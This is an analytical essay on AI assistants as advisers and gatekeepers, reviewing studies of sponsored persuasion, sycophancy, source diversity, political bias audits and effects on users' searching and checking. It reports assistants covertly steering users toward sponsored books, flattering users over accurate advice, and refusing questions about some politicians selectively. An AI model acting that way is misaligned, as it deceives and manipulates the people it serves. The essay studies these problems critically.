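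People seem to be bad at noticing when an assistant steers their choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a search engine or an assistant that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, barely above the 20% expected by chance. With an assistant that tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. Most participants didn't detect the steering, and when the researchers told the model to hide its intent, the detection rate fell below 10%.

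The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and the experiments measured influence more than harm. The experiments also tested promotion within the conversation, which OpenAI says it doesn't allow. But the results suggest that users would be unlikely to notice if a company broke such a promise.

"Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when told in advance that a chatbot intended to persuade them. A label saying only that they were talking to an AI would have told them little, since 98% of those who saw no label knew already. The two results may differ because a "Sponsored" label reveals who paid, while a statement of intent reveals what the chatbot is trying to do. If so, the second case in the table deserves more suspicion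 than advertising law usually gives it. (The EU will require OpenAI to publish a repository of its ads, which would help researchers study labelled ads but would not reveal hidden steering.)

Users' own attitudes are less clear. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people in April 2025 about ads in AI answers. Two found them acceptable and 31 found them unacceptable, and many worried about ads they wouldn't notice. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ad test had not affected its measures of consumer trust. The survey was very small and came before OpenAI's ads launched, while OpenAI has not shown the data behind its statement. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's ads are visible and many people in the survey were worried about hidden ones.

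### When the user wants to hear yes

An adviser can also fail its client even when no one else is paying it. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose the user says, "I've nearly decided on B. It's the best one, isn't it?" The assistant still rates A at 0.9 and B at 0.6 but congratulates the user on an excellent choice. This fails the loyalty test as the bribe did, except that the assistant gets the user's approval instead of the hotel's money.

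The test is less able to detect sycophancy that comes from training. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A model could therefore learn to rate B at 0.9 whenever the user already prefers B. That rating would be the model's best guess, so it would pass Grimmelmann's test, which compares the advice with the adviser's judgement but doesn't examine what shaped that judgement. The problem has arisen in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

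In 2013, Tushnet had questioned Grimmelmann's assumption that users know better than anyone else what they want and need. She asked the professors in the room whether student evaluations alone should determine how well they did their jobs. The hotel case has a reasonable answer, because the user wants a quiet night more than a compliment. A loyal assistant would say that hotel A looks quieter and leave the decision to the user. Politics is harder. If a voter remarks that independents are a wasted vote, an assistant would be a sycophant if it agreed and a Teacher if it lectured the voter on local democracy. It could instead say how independents did in the ward's last election, which would serve the voter's purpose without assuming much about what that purpose is.

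Disclosure helps less with sycophancy than with payment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. Explicit warnings that an assistant was sycophantic slightly lowered trust in it, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made people a little less inclined to use it again. The warnings did not reduce the assistant's influence or make people feel less understood by it. A company that displayed such a warning would therefore lose some return visits while giving its users little protection. To address sycophancy, a duty of loyalty would have to cover how assistants are trained, for instance by requiring developers to test whether advice changes when a user hints at a preferred answer.

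### People who are not the user

A perfectly loyal assistant could still harm people who never used it. The voter who gets a good 150-word answer may have no reason to visit the local newspaper that reported the candidates' debate. One missed visit makes no difference to the voter, but if thousands of readers skip it, the newspaper may not survive to cover the next election. Users have a long-term interest in the newspaper's survival, but sending them to its site would not make any single answer more loyal. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) treats the effect of ChatGPT's citations on publishers' visibility as a matter of media pluralism, which is a public interest rather than something owed to the person asking.

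The adviser view offers less protection to people whom an answer describes than to users. The Munich publisher that Google's overview associated with scams was not the one searching. If the overview was an honest mistake, Google had not been disloyal to the reader, and the publisher would have no grounds for complaint under the loyalty test. Defamation law protects the person described, so an adviser theory can supplement it but can't replace it.

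The public also has an interest in people hearing things they didn't choose to hear. *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), a reply to Grimmelmann, describes a hypothetical service called Balanced Social Media that flags doubtful claims and occasionally shows users material from the other side, for example after ten stories in a row from outlets with the same politics. Users learn about these features when they sign up but can't turn them off. The paper argues that Grimmelmann's test might let a government ban the service as disloyal because it deliberately shows people things they would rather not see. More broadly, a system built around listeners' preferences could leave people in information silos, where speakers can't reach anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

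Grimmelmann could answer that people who join such a service have chosen it. The reply anticipates this by arguing that they would still receive particular items they did not want. But any adviser worth having sometimes tells people things they don't want to hear, as when a doctor brings up a patient's smoking. The objection counts against a law requiring every assistant to follow its users' tastes as closely as possible, but much less against one that covers only hidden payments and misstated judgements. Such a law would not affect Balanced Social Media, because the service tells its users what it is doing.

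## Whether assistants select sources and viewpoints neutrally

An assistant can be open with its users and still mention one party far more often than another. That would be a problem on all three views. A conduit should add no bias of its own, a biased editor with millions of readers has a lot of power, and a biased adviser misleads its client. Researchers audit assistants for bias by asking them many questions and counting the sources, outlets or parties in their answers. But a count can reveal bias only if the auditor has decided what an unbiased count would be.

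### What neutral selection would be

Suppose four parties are standing in an election, and an auditor asks an assistant many neutral questions about it. The simplest benchmark is equal exposure. That suits our voter, who asked who was standing, but in a national election it would give a party with a few dozen members as much space as the government. Exposure in proportion to votes avoids this, but it favours whoever did well last time and gives a new party nothing. Exposure in proportion to audience follows what people read and search for, which may depend on what search engines showed them earlier. Damião and colleagues also point out this circularity. Weighting by reliability gives more space to sources that get their facts right, but someone has to rate them, and the method makes more sense for newspapers than for parties.

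Once the auditor has picked a benchmark, a simple measure of bias is:

gap = ½ × the sum, over all parties, of |share of exposure − benchmark share|

The gap is 0 when exposure matches the benchmark exactly. Otherwise it equals the share of exposure that would have to move between parties to produce a match. (Halving the sum stops each move from counting twice, once for the party that loses exposure and once for the party that gains it.)

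Suppose four parties, A to D, get 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the assistant's mentions, and they won 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the vote. The differences are 10, 0, 5 and 5 percentage points, which total 20. The gap is half the total, or 0.10. Against equal shares of 25%, the differences are 25, 5, 10 and 20 points, which total 60, so the gap is 0.30. For a reliability benchmark, suppose a fact-checker scores the accuracy of the parties' published claims and gives A and B three points each and C and D two each.

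| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Party D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's mentions | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | |
| Benchmark: vote shares | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Benchmark: accuracy scores | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Benchmark: equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.30 |

Party D can cite the 0.30 and the developer can cite the 0.10, and both calculations are correct. In real audits too, the size of the bias can depend on the benchmark even when its direction does not. In the five EU countries that Damião and colleagues studied, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points above its result in the previous election, 30 above its standing in the polls and 17 above its share of media coverage.

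The gap also has weaknesses. It doesn't show direction, so an assistant that gave the parties 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% would also score 0.10 against the vote shares, even though it favoured the small parties. It ignores tone, and chance inflates it in small samples. An assistant that chose each mention at random in proportion to the vote shares would have an average gap of about 0.14 after 20 mentions and 0.015 after 2,000, so an auditor with only 20 mentions could easily mistake it for a biased one.

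### Fewer sources in each answer

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* is the largest comparison of AI search with ordinary search. It covers 55,936 queries sent in the summer of 2025 to Google, Bing and six AI search products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot, Google's AI Mode and xAI's Grok. Most of the queries were trending topics in the United States or related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 were controversial questions from Quora.

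On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 websites, while the first page of search results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 websites. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%.

Across all answers combined, though, AI search spread its citations slightly more evenly among websites than the search engines did. The researchers measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every website appears equally often and close to 1 if a few websites get nearly all the appearances. All six AI products scored lower than both search engines, but only Gemini and Grok, which cited the fewest sources, had a statistically significant difference from both.

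These results are compatible. If a search engine shows everyone the same ten websites, and an assistant shows each user four websites chosen from a list of a hundred, each user of the assistant sees less variety, but the users as a group see more. The wider pool is good for small websites that want an audience, but it does little for the voter, who reads one answer.

The pooled result also depends on the study's design, because six AI products will between them find more unusual websites than two search engines. Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the citations in the AI sample, and it tended to cite websites with little traffic. The websites ChatGPT cited were, on average, about as popular as Google's. When an AI answer and a results page had a website in common, it was most often the search engine's top result, so AI search may still reinforce the websites that benefit most from ordinary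 search.

The extra websites did not make the answers more reliable. Gemini's citations had the lowest credibility of the eight systems, based on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores outlets for political lean and factual accuracy. Wikipedia, which Media Bias/Fact Check scores slightly below the midpoint, made up 41% of Gemini's rated citations. Many readers would be happy with an answer based on Wikipedia, so Gemini's result partly reflects Media Bias/Fact Check's opinion of Wikipedia.

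### News from fewer outlets

For news, the assistants looked narrower even when researchers pooled the answers. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) compared Google News with three models that could search the web: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, the researchers asked each system for the latest news on 24 topics, such as the Gaza war, US tariffs and Poland's presidential election.

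Over the week, Google News showed about 20 different outlets per topic, Gemini 15, Claude 13 and GPT-4o-mini 11. The difference between Gemini and Google News could have been due to chance. GPT-4o-mini returned almost as many links as Google News (1,657 against 1,677), but its links came from 127 websites, compared with 291 for Google News. It was also the only model whose links were spread significantly less evenly across outlets than those of Google News.

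This appears to conflict with the finding that AI search draws on a wider pool, probably mainly because the comparison here was with Google News. Google News collects news from many outlets, so it is harder to match than a general results page. The models were also small and are now old, and they had instructions to return only a list of ten articles, which is not how most people ask an assistant for news.

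Kerche and colleagues found that breadth also depends on who is asking. They took 1,901 events that made the news in nine Latin American countries in April and May 2025 and turned each into a question. They sent the questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four models, in English or the local language, from the United States or the country where the event happened.

They measured breadth as an effective number of outlets, based on how often two outlets match when each is picked at random from a different, randomly chosen answer. If they match 2% of the time, the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, the same as for a system that drew evenly on 50 outlets. This is a better measure than a count of outlets, because a system could name hundreds of outlets once each and rely on the same five the rest of the time.

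For questions in English about a single country, all four models drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines. For questions in the local language, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar still drew on fewer, but Grok 3 drew on more, as did Claude 3.5 Haiku for users inside the country. The local-language results were mixed partly because the search engines themselves drew on fewer effective outlets for local users. Across all nine countries combined, Google drew on about 124 effective outlets for English speakers in the United States and 77 for local people searching in their own language.

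Taken at face value, the three audits agree most closely that a single AI answer shows a reader fewer sources than a page of search results. They disagree about the overall pool of sources, which looked wider for general queries in the United States, narrower for world news in English, and wider or narrower in Latin America depending on the model and the language. Whether AI search is broader or narrower than ordinary search therefore depends on the product, the type of question and the user.

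### Local sources and other languages

The clearest result for Latin America is that all four models returned a smaller share of domestic news outlets than search engines did. When local users searched in their own language, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The models' shares were lower by between 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.6 points for Perplexity. Kerche and colleagues point out that domestic coverage can suffer in the long run, because outlets that get fewer visitors earn less from subscriptions and advertising.

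The loss is smaller than the differences that already existed between countries and between search engines. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets averaged more than half of the news sources on every system, and countries with fewer registered websites generally had lower domestic shares. In Peru, the gap between Google and the other search engines was more than 20 points. Google returned the least domestic news of the three search engines. GPT-4o-mini's shortfall relative to Google alone was not statistically significant, and in Peru and El Salvador GPT-4o-mini returned more domestic news than Google.

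The right share of domestic news is also debatable. A newspaper in Lima will usually know more about a scandal in Lima than an American broadcaster, but a foreign outlet may report what a government has kept out of the local press. Kerche and colleagues accept this and want a mixture of domestic and foreign sources. Their results show that the models moved the mixture away from domestic sources, but not how far it should move back.

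The language of a question affects more than the choice of outlets. Kuai, Brantner and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbot accountability in the age of algorithmic gatekeeping*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. The answers differed significantly between languages in how up to date and accurate they were, which sources they used, how they credited those sources and how well they followed norms of impartiality. An earlier paper by the same lead author, as Minici and colleagues summarise it, found more factual errors in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified Chinese. Taiwan uses Traditional Chinese, so if the same was true of election answers, Taiwan's voters got less accurate information than readers in mainland China. Copilot has changed a great deal since early 2024, but the result is a good reason not to judge an assistant's neutrality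 from tests in English alone.

### Which outlets the models favour

Each model that Minici and colleagues tested had recognisable source preferences. Claude often used official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Human Rights Watch. The researchers thought this might be an attempt to rely less on journalists by using original sources. But a government's account of its own policy is both a primary source and advocacy, so readers could end up with less independent scrutiny. Gemini gave unusual prominence to Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency.

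Commercial agreements may also affect which sources assistants favor. GPT-4o-mini ranked 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships higher than the other systems did, and gave them a larger share of its links. A critic of the adviser view would worry about this because users don't know that the publisher and the assistant's developer have a contract.

The finding doesn't show that OpenAI set out to favour its partners. An agreement can give an assistant access to articles that other assistants can't read, and OpenAI may have signed up the outlets that its models already used most. Comparing the same outlets before and after they signed would help separate these explanations. The effect also varied between partners. The Guardian announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, but three months later all three models gave it less prominence than Google News did.

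Whether the assistants chose more reliable outlets than Google News depended on who rated the outlets. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, GPT-4o-mini chose more factual outlets than Google News, Gemini chose similar ones and Claude chose slightly less factual ones. By Wikipedia editors' consensus ratings, all three models chose more reliable outlets than Google News. An assistant that weighted sources by reliability would therefore favour different outlets depending on which ratings it used.

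### Political lean

Studies of political lean can seem to contradict each other because they use different baselines. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias* used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings to score cited websites from −10 for the far left to 10 for the far right. All eight systems, including Google and Bing, averaged slightly left of zero. Minici and colleagues used the same organisation's ratings but compared the models with Google News rather than zero. GPT-4o-mini and Claude chose outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini chose outlets slightly further to the left.

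An assistant can be left of centre on the rating scale and still be to the right of Google News, for example if Google News averaged −2 and the assistant averaged −1. Calling the assistant "left-leaning" or "right-leaning" without stating the comparison would be misleading.

An answer's average source rating can also hide how partisan its individual sources are. *Source Coverage* counted an answer as neutral if its sources averaged exactly zero, so an answer citing outlets at −6 and 6 passes, while one citing only a moderate newspaper at −0.5 fails. Only 16% of Grok's answers passed, the lowest share of the AI products, despite public claims that Grok is balanced. Given how the test works, this is weak evidence of partisanship, especially because Grok cites so few sources. The share of citations that go to strongly partisan outlets is more informative. For Gemini, 6.4% of rated citations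 went to outlets beyond −5.

Damião and colleagues counted which parties and issues an answer mentioned, rather than rating its sources. Before the 2024 elections in Europe and the United States, they questioned Copilot, which could search the web, and GPT-4o, which could not. Overall, the models were more balanced than the search engines. In Europe, GPT-4o mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would predict, but not more than media coverage would. It also mentioned Green parties more than most of the benchmarks predicted. In the United States, it mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to the whole population, whereas Google strongly favoured issues that mattered more to Republicans.

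An audit that counts sources can find the opposite leaning from one that counts mentions. If a left-leaning newspaper publishes an attack on a radical-right party, the article counts as left in the first audit and right in the second. That could explain much of the difference between this study and others that found search engines leaning left. The model results also rest on only 205 or 174 answers (the paper gives both totals), spread over two models and six countries, so the chance gaps described earlier are a serious concern.

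The counts are also harder to interpret because both models refused some election questions, at rates that varied a lot between countries. An assistant that answers questions about one party and refuses questions about another is slanted even if every answer it gives is balanced. Li and Sinnamon cite an early example, a 2023 audit in which Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, refused 90% of queries about Vladimir Putin but refused far fewer about other politicians.

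### Developers' own tests

AI developers mostly test something else. They check how a model writes about politics when asked, and not which sources it finds.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested the company's models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from a charged liberal version to a charged conservative one. A model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The older models' worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for the reasoning model o3. The GPT-5 models, then new, scored about 30% lower overall than OpenAI's earlier models. Bias appeared mainly with charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more of it than charged conservative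 ones.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The figure is small partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of answers were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1% of those. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that Minici and colleagues cite for 2025, 0.01% would be 250,000 answers a day. More importantly, OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. The results therefore can't show whether an assistant relied on a lopsided set of pages, even if it wrote about them fairly.

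Anthropic published its test a month later, at a time when, as Fortune (2025) reported, the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In each pair, people with opposite politics ask for the same kind of help, for example an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A Claude model then graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful (even-handedness), whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused. The scores for even-handedness were these:

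| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic considers the differences among the top four negligible. The comparison with GPT-5 is less clear because Claude had its usual system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had none. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably affect the result.

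Because a Claude model grading Claude could favour it, Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. High agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both graders share.

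Even-handedness in this sense means treating two sides consistently. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers, so it could score well by writing equally one-sided essays for two people who would each see only their own. The test also pairs the American left with the American right, so a model could treat both large parties identically and never mention the two independents in our voter's ward. Where the evidence strongly favours one side, equally strong essays for both would misrepresent it.

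The scores cover models that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published before the US midterm elections, restated the aim of giving accurate and balanced answers. In the July 2026 system card (a technical report on a model's safety tests) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model performed comparably to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in tests that included checks for bias.

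### Whether neutrality is possible at all

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can't keep a promise of neutrality, because the political spectrum has no neutral point and even a moderate view is a political position. Silence isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever side is already stronger. The paper also argues that outsiders can't verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and nobody can fully know a developer's intentions.

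Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. The people who write and select training data, and those who rate a model's answers, have political views. A model's wording also varies from one run to the next, so a model that is balanced on average could still give a particular voter a slanted answer.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes a related distinction that the philosopher John Rawls drew for governments, between neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects. Rawls thought it futile to pursue neutral effects, because any set of institutions will help some ways of life flourish more than others. Similarly, a developer could aim to favour no political party and still help one. For example, an assistant that made policies easier to compare would help parties with detailed manifestos and hurt those that campaign on personality.

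This is a good argument against a developer who claims to have no political effect. It is less damaging to a developer who names a benchmark. Once someone has chosen vote shares, an assistant can match them closely, and an auditor can check. The political judgement lies in choosing vote shares over equal shares, and no measurement can make that choice. Fisher and colleagues reach a similar place by borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it, four for a single answer, three for a whole system and one for the market. Applied to a question about whether the council should close the library, they might work like this:

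| Approach | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer. | The voter learns nothing. |
| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the library's current budget. | The fact can look like an endorsement. |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable positions. | The answer gets long, and someone must decide what is reasonable. |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted. | A slanted answer can persuade people despite its label. |
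| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users, and comparable politicians, alike. | It can't adapt to what a user needs, and everyone may get the same slant. |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's own politics. | It may reinforce what the user already thinks. |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's known leanings. | The leanings remain. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Different assistants lean in different directions. | Users may see contradictory answers, or use only one assistant. |

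Several of these conflict. For example, an assistant can't give everyone the same answer and also match each user's politics. "Reflective neutrality" is an odd use of the word "neutrality", since most people would call it telling users what they want to hear.

The formal definition of neutrality through diversity also needs refinement, because it requires only that the answers of different assistants vary by more than some threshold. On a scale from −10 to 10, two assistants at −3 and 3 have the same variance as two at 2 and 8, but the second two are both on the right. A diverse market would need assistants on both sides of the issue, and users would need to know which was which. Fisher and colleagues suggest informing users with a "political nutrition label" that has separate entries for matters such as economic and social policy.

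They also tested models from early 2025. When asked for opinions on political topics, GPT-4o set out several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21%. The researchers decided that models should simply answer questions about statements from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. By their standard this was needless hedging, but someone who considered the questions politically contested would call it balance. A developer that wants to be even-handed about political questions first has to decide which questions are political, and people disagree about that.

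### What audits miss

Audits go out of date quickly. Kerche and colleagues published their results in 2026, but the models they tested dated from 2024 and 2025. Even a small update can change how an assistant searches. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, one version of ChatGPT retrieved about half as many pages per answer as the version before it, so an audit of one might be of little use in predicting which outlets the other would show.

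An audit's results can also depend on how researchers access the model. Minici and Kerche and their colleagues used companies' developer interfaces, where the instructions and search settings may differ from those in the consumer product. Anthropic now reports many of its safety results for both kinds of access. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests through the developer interface and to 99.5% on the consumer website, where it had a system prompt. Those requests weren't about political balance, but the difference shows how much a company's instructions can change a model's behaviour. An audit through the developer interface could therefore find a slant that consumers never see, or miss one that they do.

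Most audits also remove personalisation deliberately, using fresh accounts and private browser windows. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out what a long-standing user would see. Minici and colleagues partly addressed this problem by describing the reader to the model as, for example, rich or poor and left-wing or right-wing. None of the 16 combinations significantly changed the results. This is some evidence that a few words in a prompt don't skew the results, but much weaker evidence about an assistant that remembers months of conversations in which a user has complained about one party every week.

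The choice of questions can also distort an audit's results. Researchers need standard questions to compare systems, but real users ask about their own circumstances, add opinions and follow up. Minici and colleagues note that earlier studies often gave models political questionnaires with fixed options, which may exaggerate bias compared with ordinary questions. An audit that uses only neutral questions can understate bias, because it would miss the effect of a user's wording. In their 2023 audit, Li and Sinnamon used real searches that ranged from "renewable energy is important" to "why alternative energy is bad" and found signs that the emotional tone of the question carried over into the answer.

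Auditors can repeat a question to measure how much of a result is due to chance, but the measurement depends on which sources they count. When Minici and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini ten times on each of ten topics, the lists of links from different runs typically overlapped by 80%. Jiang and colleagues found much more variation in the full set of pages that a later version of ChatGPT retrieved, most of which users never see.

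Those unseen pages are the hardest limit to overcome. *Source Coverage* deliberately counted only the citations that users see. Kerche and colleagues counted every page a model retrieved where they could, but for GPT-4o-mini they had only the citations, so their comparison between models doesn't measure quite the same thing for each. Suppose an assistant answers our voter with four citations, all to pages about the two largest parties. It may have retrieved 30 pages, 28 of them about those parties, in which case the search had skewed the results before the model chose what to cite. Or it may have retrieved five pages about each of the six candidates and left out the independents when choosing. An audit of citations would find the same gap in both cases, but the developer would have to fix the search in the first and the model in the second.

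## Whether assistants change what people ask, check and believe

A lopsided set of sources matters only if it affects the people who read the answer. An assistant could change what they ask, whether they check the answer, or what they believe. Our voter might type "independent candidates" into a search engine but ask an assistant, "Aren't the independents a wasted vote?" They might then read the 150-word answer without opening the council's list, and form a different opinion of the candidates than they would have from a page of links.

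These effects can occur separately. People can ask slanted questions and get balanced answers, or stop opening sources and still be well informed.

### What people ask

The best-known experiment on what people ask is now dated, because it used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research a disputed topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay about it. They randomly gave each person an ordinary search engine, an assistant, or the same assistant with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, so the source material could not explain any difference between the groups.

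The researchers subtracted the share of each person's queries that went against their existing view from the share that favoured it. The difference averaged 1% with the search engine, 15% with the assistant and 16% with the assistant that showed links. People made only three or four queries each, so 15% means roughly half a query more for their own side than against it. The two assistant results were 0.76 and 0.60 standard deviations above the search engine's; by convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. People also tended to write to the assistant at greater length and with more feeling. For example, one participant complained about greedy colleges before asking a leading question about student debt.

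Despite the slanted questions, attitudes barely moved in any of the three groups, and the essays were equally one-sided in all of them. But when participants then read two new articles, one on each side, the assistant's users favoured the article that matched their existing view by a wider margin. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for users of the search engine.

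Counting queries may also exaggerate the difference between the tools, because it misses how selectively search engine users chose results to open. On average, they opened 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. Assistant users may have shown some of that selectivity in their questions instead.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the assistant's documents and instructions so that it agreed or disagreed with the user:

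| Measure | Assistant agreed | Assistant was neutral | Assistant disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the user's view, minus those against | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Essay sentences for the user's view, minus those against | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Attitude change towards the user's original view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

People asked far more one-sided questions when the assistant agreed with them, which makes sycophancy a problem for search as well as for advice. An assistant that disagreed hardly changed their questions, though their essays became more balanced. The neutral group came from the first experiment, so only the comparison between the agreeing and disagreeing assistants was fully randomised. Participants did not rate the agreeing assistant as significantly more biased than the neutral one, which suggests that people have trouble noticing bias in their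 own favour.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, did more to separate the user's wording from the system's answer. They ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. They call a query narrow if it leans in one direction, such as "nuclear energy is bad". When 768 people wrote search terms on six topics, between 9% and 34% of the terms were narrow, depending on the topic. The terms tended to match people's existing beliefs, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In a similar study about food and drink, only 8% of people said they had been looking for confirmation, so most of them were probably not deliberately matching their search terms to their beliefs.

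To test whether the wording of a search affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite terms. Afterwards, people's beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned term by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The difference disappeared when the researchers showed 251 other people the same results regardless of their term, so the search results had changed people's beliefs, rather than the act of typing a slanted term.

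ChatGPT's answers had similar effects in a study of 774 people, even though each answer acknowledged the other side. Opposite queries produced differences of 0.53 standard deviations for gas prices (0.54 for Google), 0.53 for crime rates (0.29 for Google) and 0.50 for nuclear energy (1.39 for Google). The ChatGPT and Google results came from separate studies, and the model was GPT-3.5, but they provide no evidence that a chatbot consistently amplifies a question's slant more than a search engine does.

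The developer can change this without the user doing anything. In a later study, 793 people asked a chatbot their own questions about age and mental ability. For half of them, the chatbot was instructed to be as relevant and accurate as possible. For the other half, it was instructed to give a balanced view with several perspectives, in answers of about the same length. People who read the balanced answers had more positive beliefs about how mental abilities change with age, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and rated the answers just as useful and relevant as the other group did.

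People wrote their questions without knowing which version they would get, so the hidden instructions must have caused the difference. This is the clearest case here of an assistant's design, rather than the user's wording, changing a belief. The study measured only whether beliefs moved, so it doesn't show that the broad answers left people with more accurate ones.

Users can correct for some of this themselves. In a study of caffeine, asking people to imagine the results of the opposite search term before they searched cut the gap in beliefs by almost half. Asking them to run a second search did not help.

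### What people check

The most widely cited figures on checking come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, typically 67 words long. Their next steps differed depending on whether one appeared:

| What the user did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
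|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows overviews more often for long queries and questions, which people may treat differently even without an overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted the same data for the type of query and each person's habits. For the shortest queries, the odds of clicking were still about half as high with an overview, though the gap narrowed as queries got longer. Overviews had a much weaker link with ending the session for searches that began with a question word, because people often stopped after such searches with or without an overview.

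Pew's researchers caution that their data can't show cause and effect. Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, so it could not be certain what each person had seen in March. It also counted a session as over if the person left the browser for just five seconds.

A randomised experiment has since supported the main finding. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For some of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the overview was removed and 0.38 when it was shown, a reduction of 38%. On searches that triggered no overview, the groups clicked equally often, as expected if the overviews caused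 the difference.

In a later summary of the work, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and found that overviews made searches with no clicks 34.5% more common. People who did click stayed on the pages about as long in both groups, which is evidence against Google's claim that overviews send websites better-quality visits. Participants without overviews found searching no harder than those with them. The sample included only people using Chrome on a desktop computer, so the effect on phones could be different.

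Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean less checking. The voter usually has to open a page to get an answer from a list of links, but can read the date of polling day in an overview and may lose nothing by stopping there. Clicks on the sources an overview cites are a closer measure of checking, and they are rare. Pew's figure of 1% is a share of visits, while Agarwal and Sen found that these links received about 8% of all clicks. The two are compatible, since about one in nine of the clicks that Pew recorded on pages with an overview went to a cited source. Neither figure shows how many of the readers who clicked compared the source with the answer.

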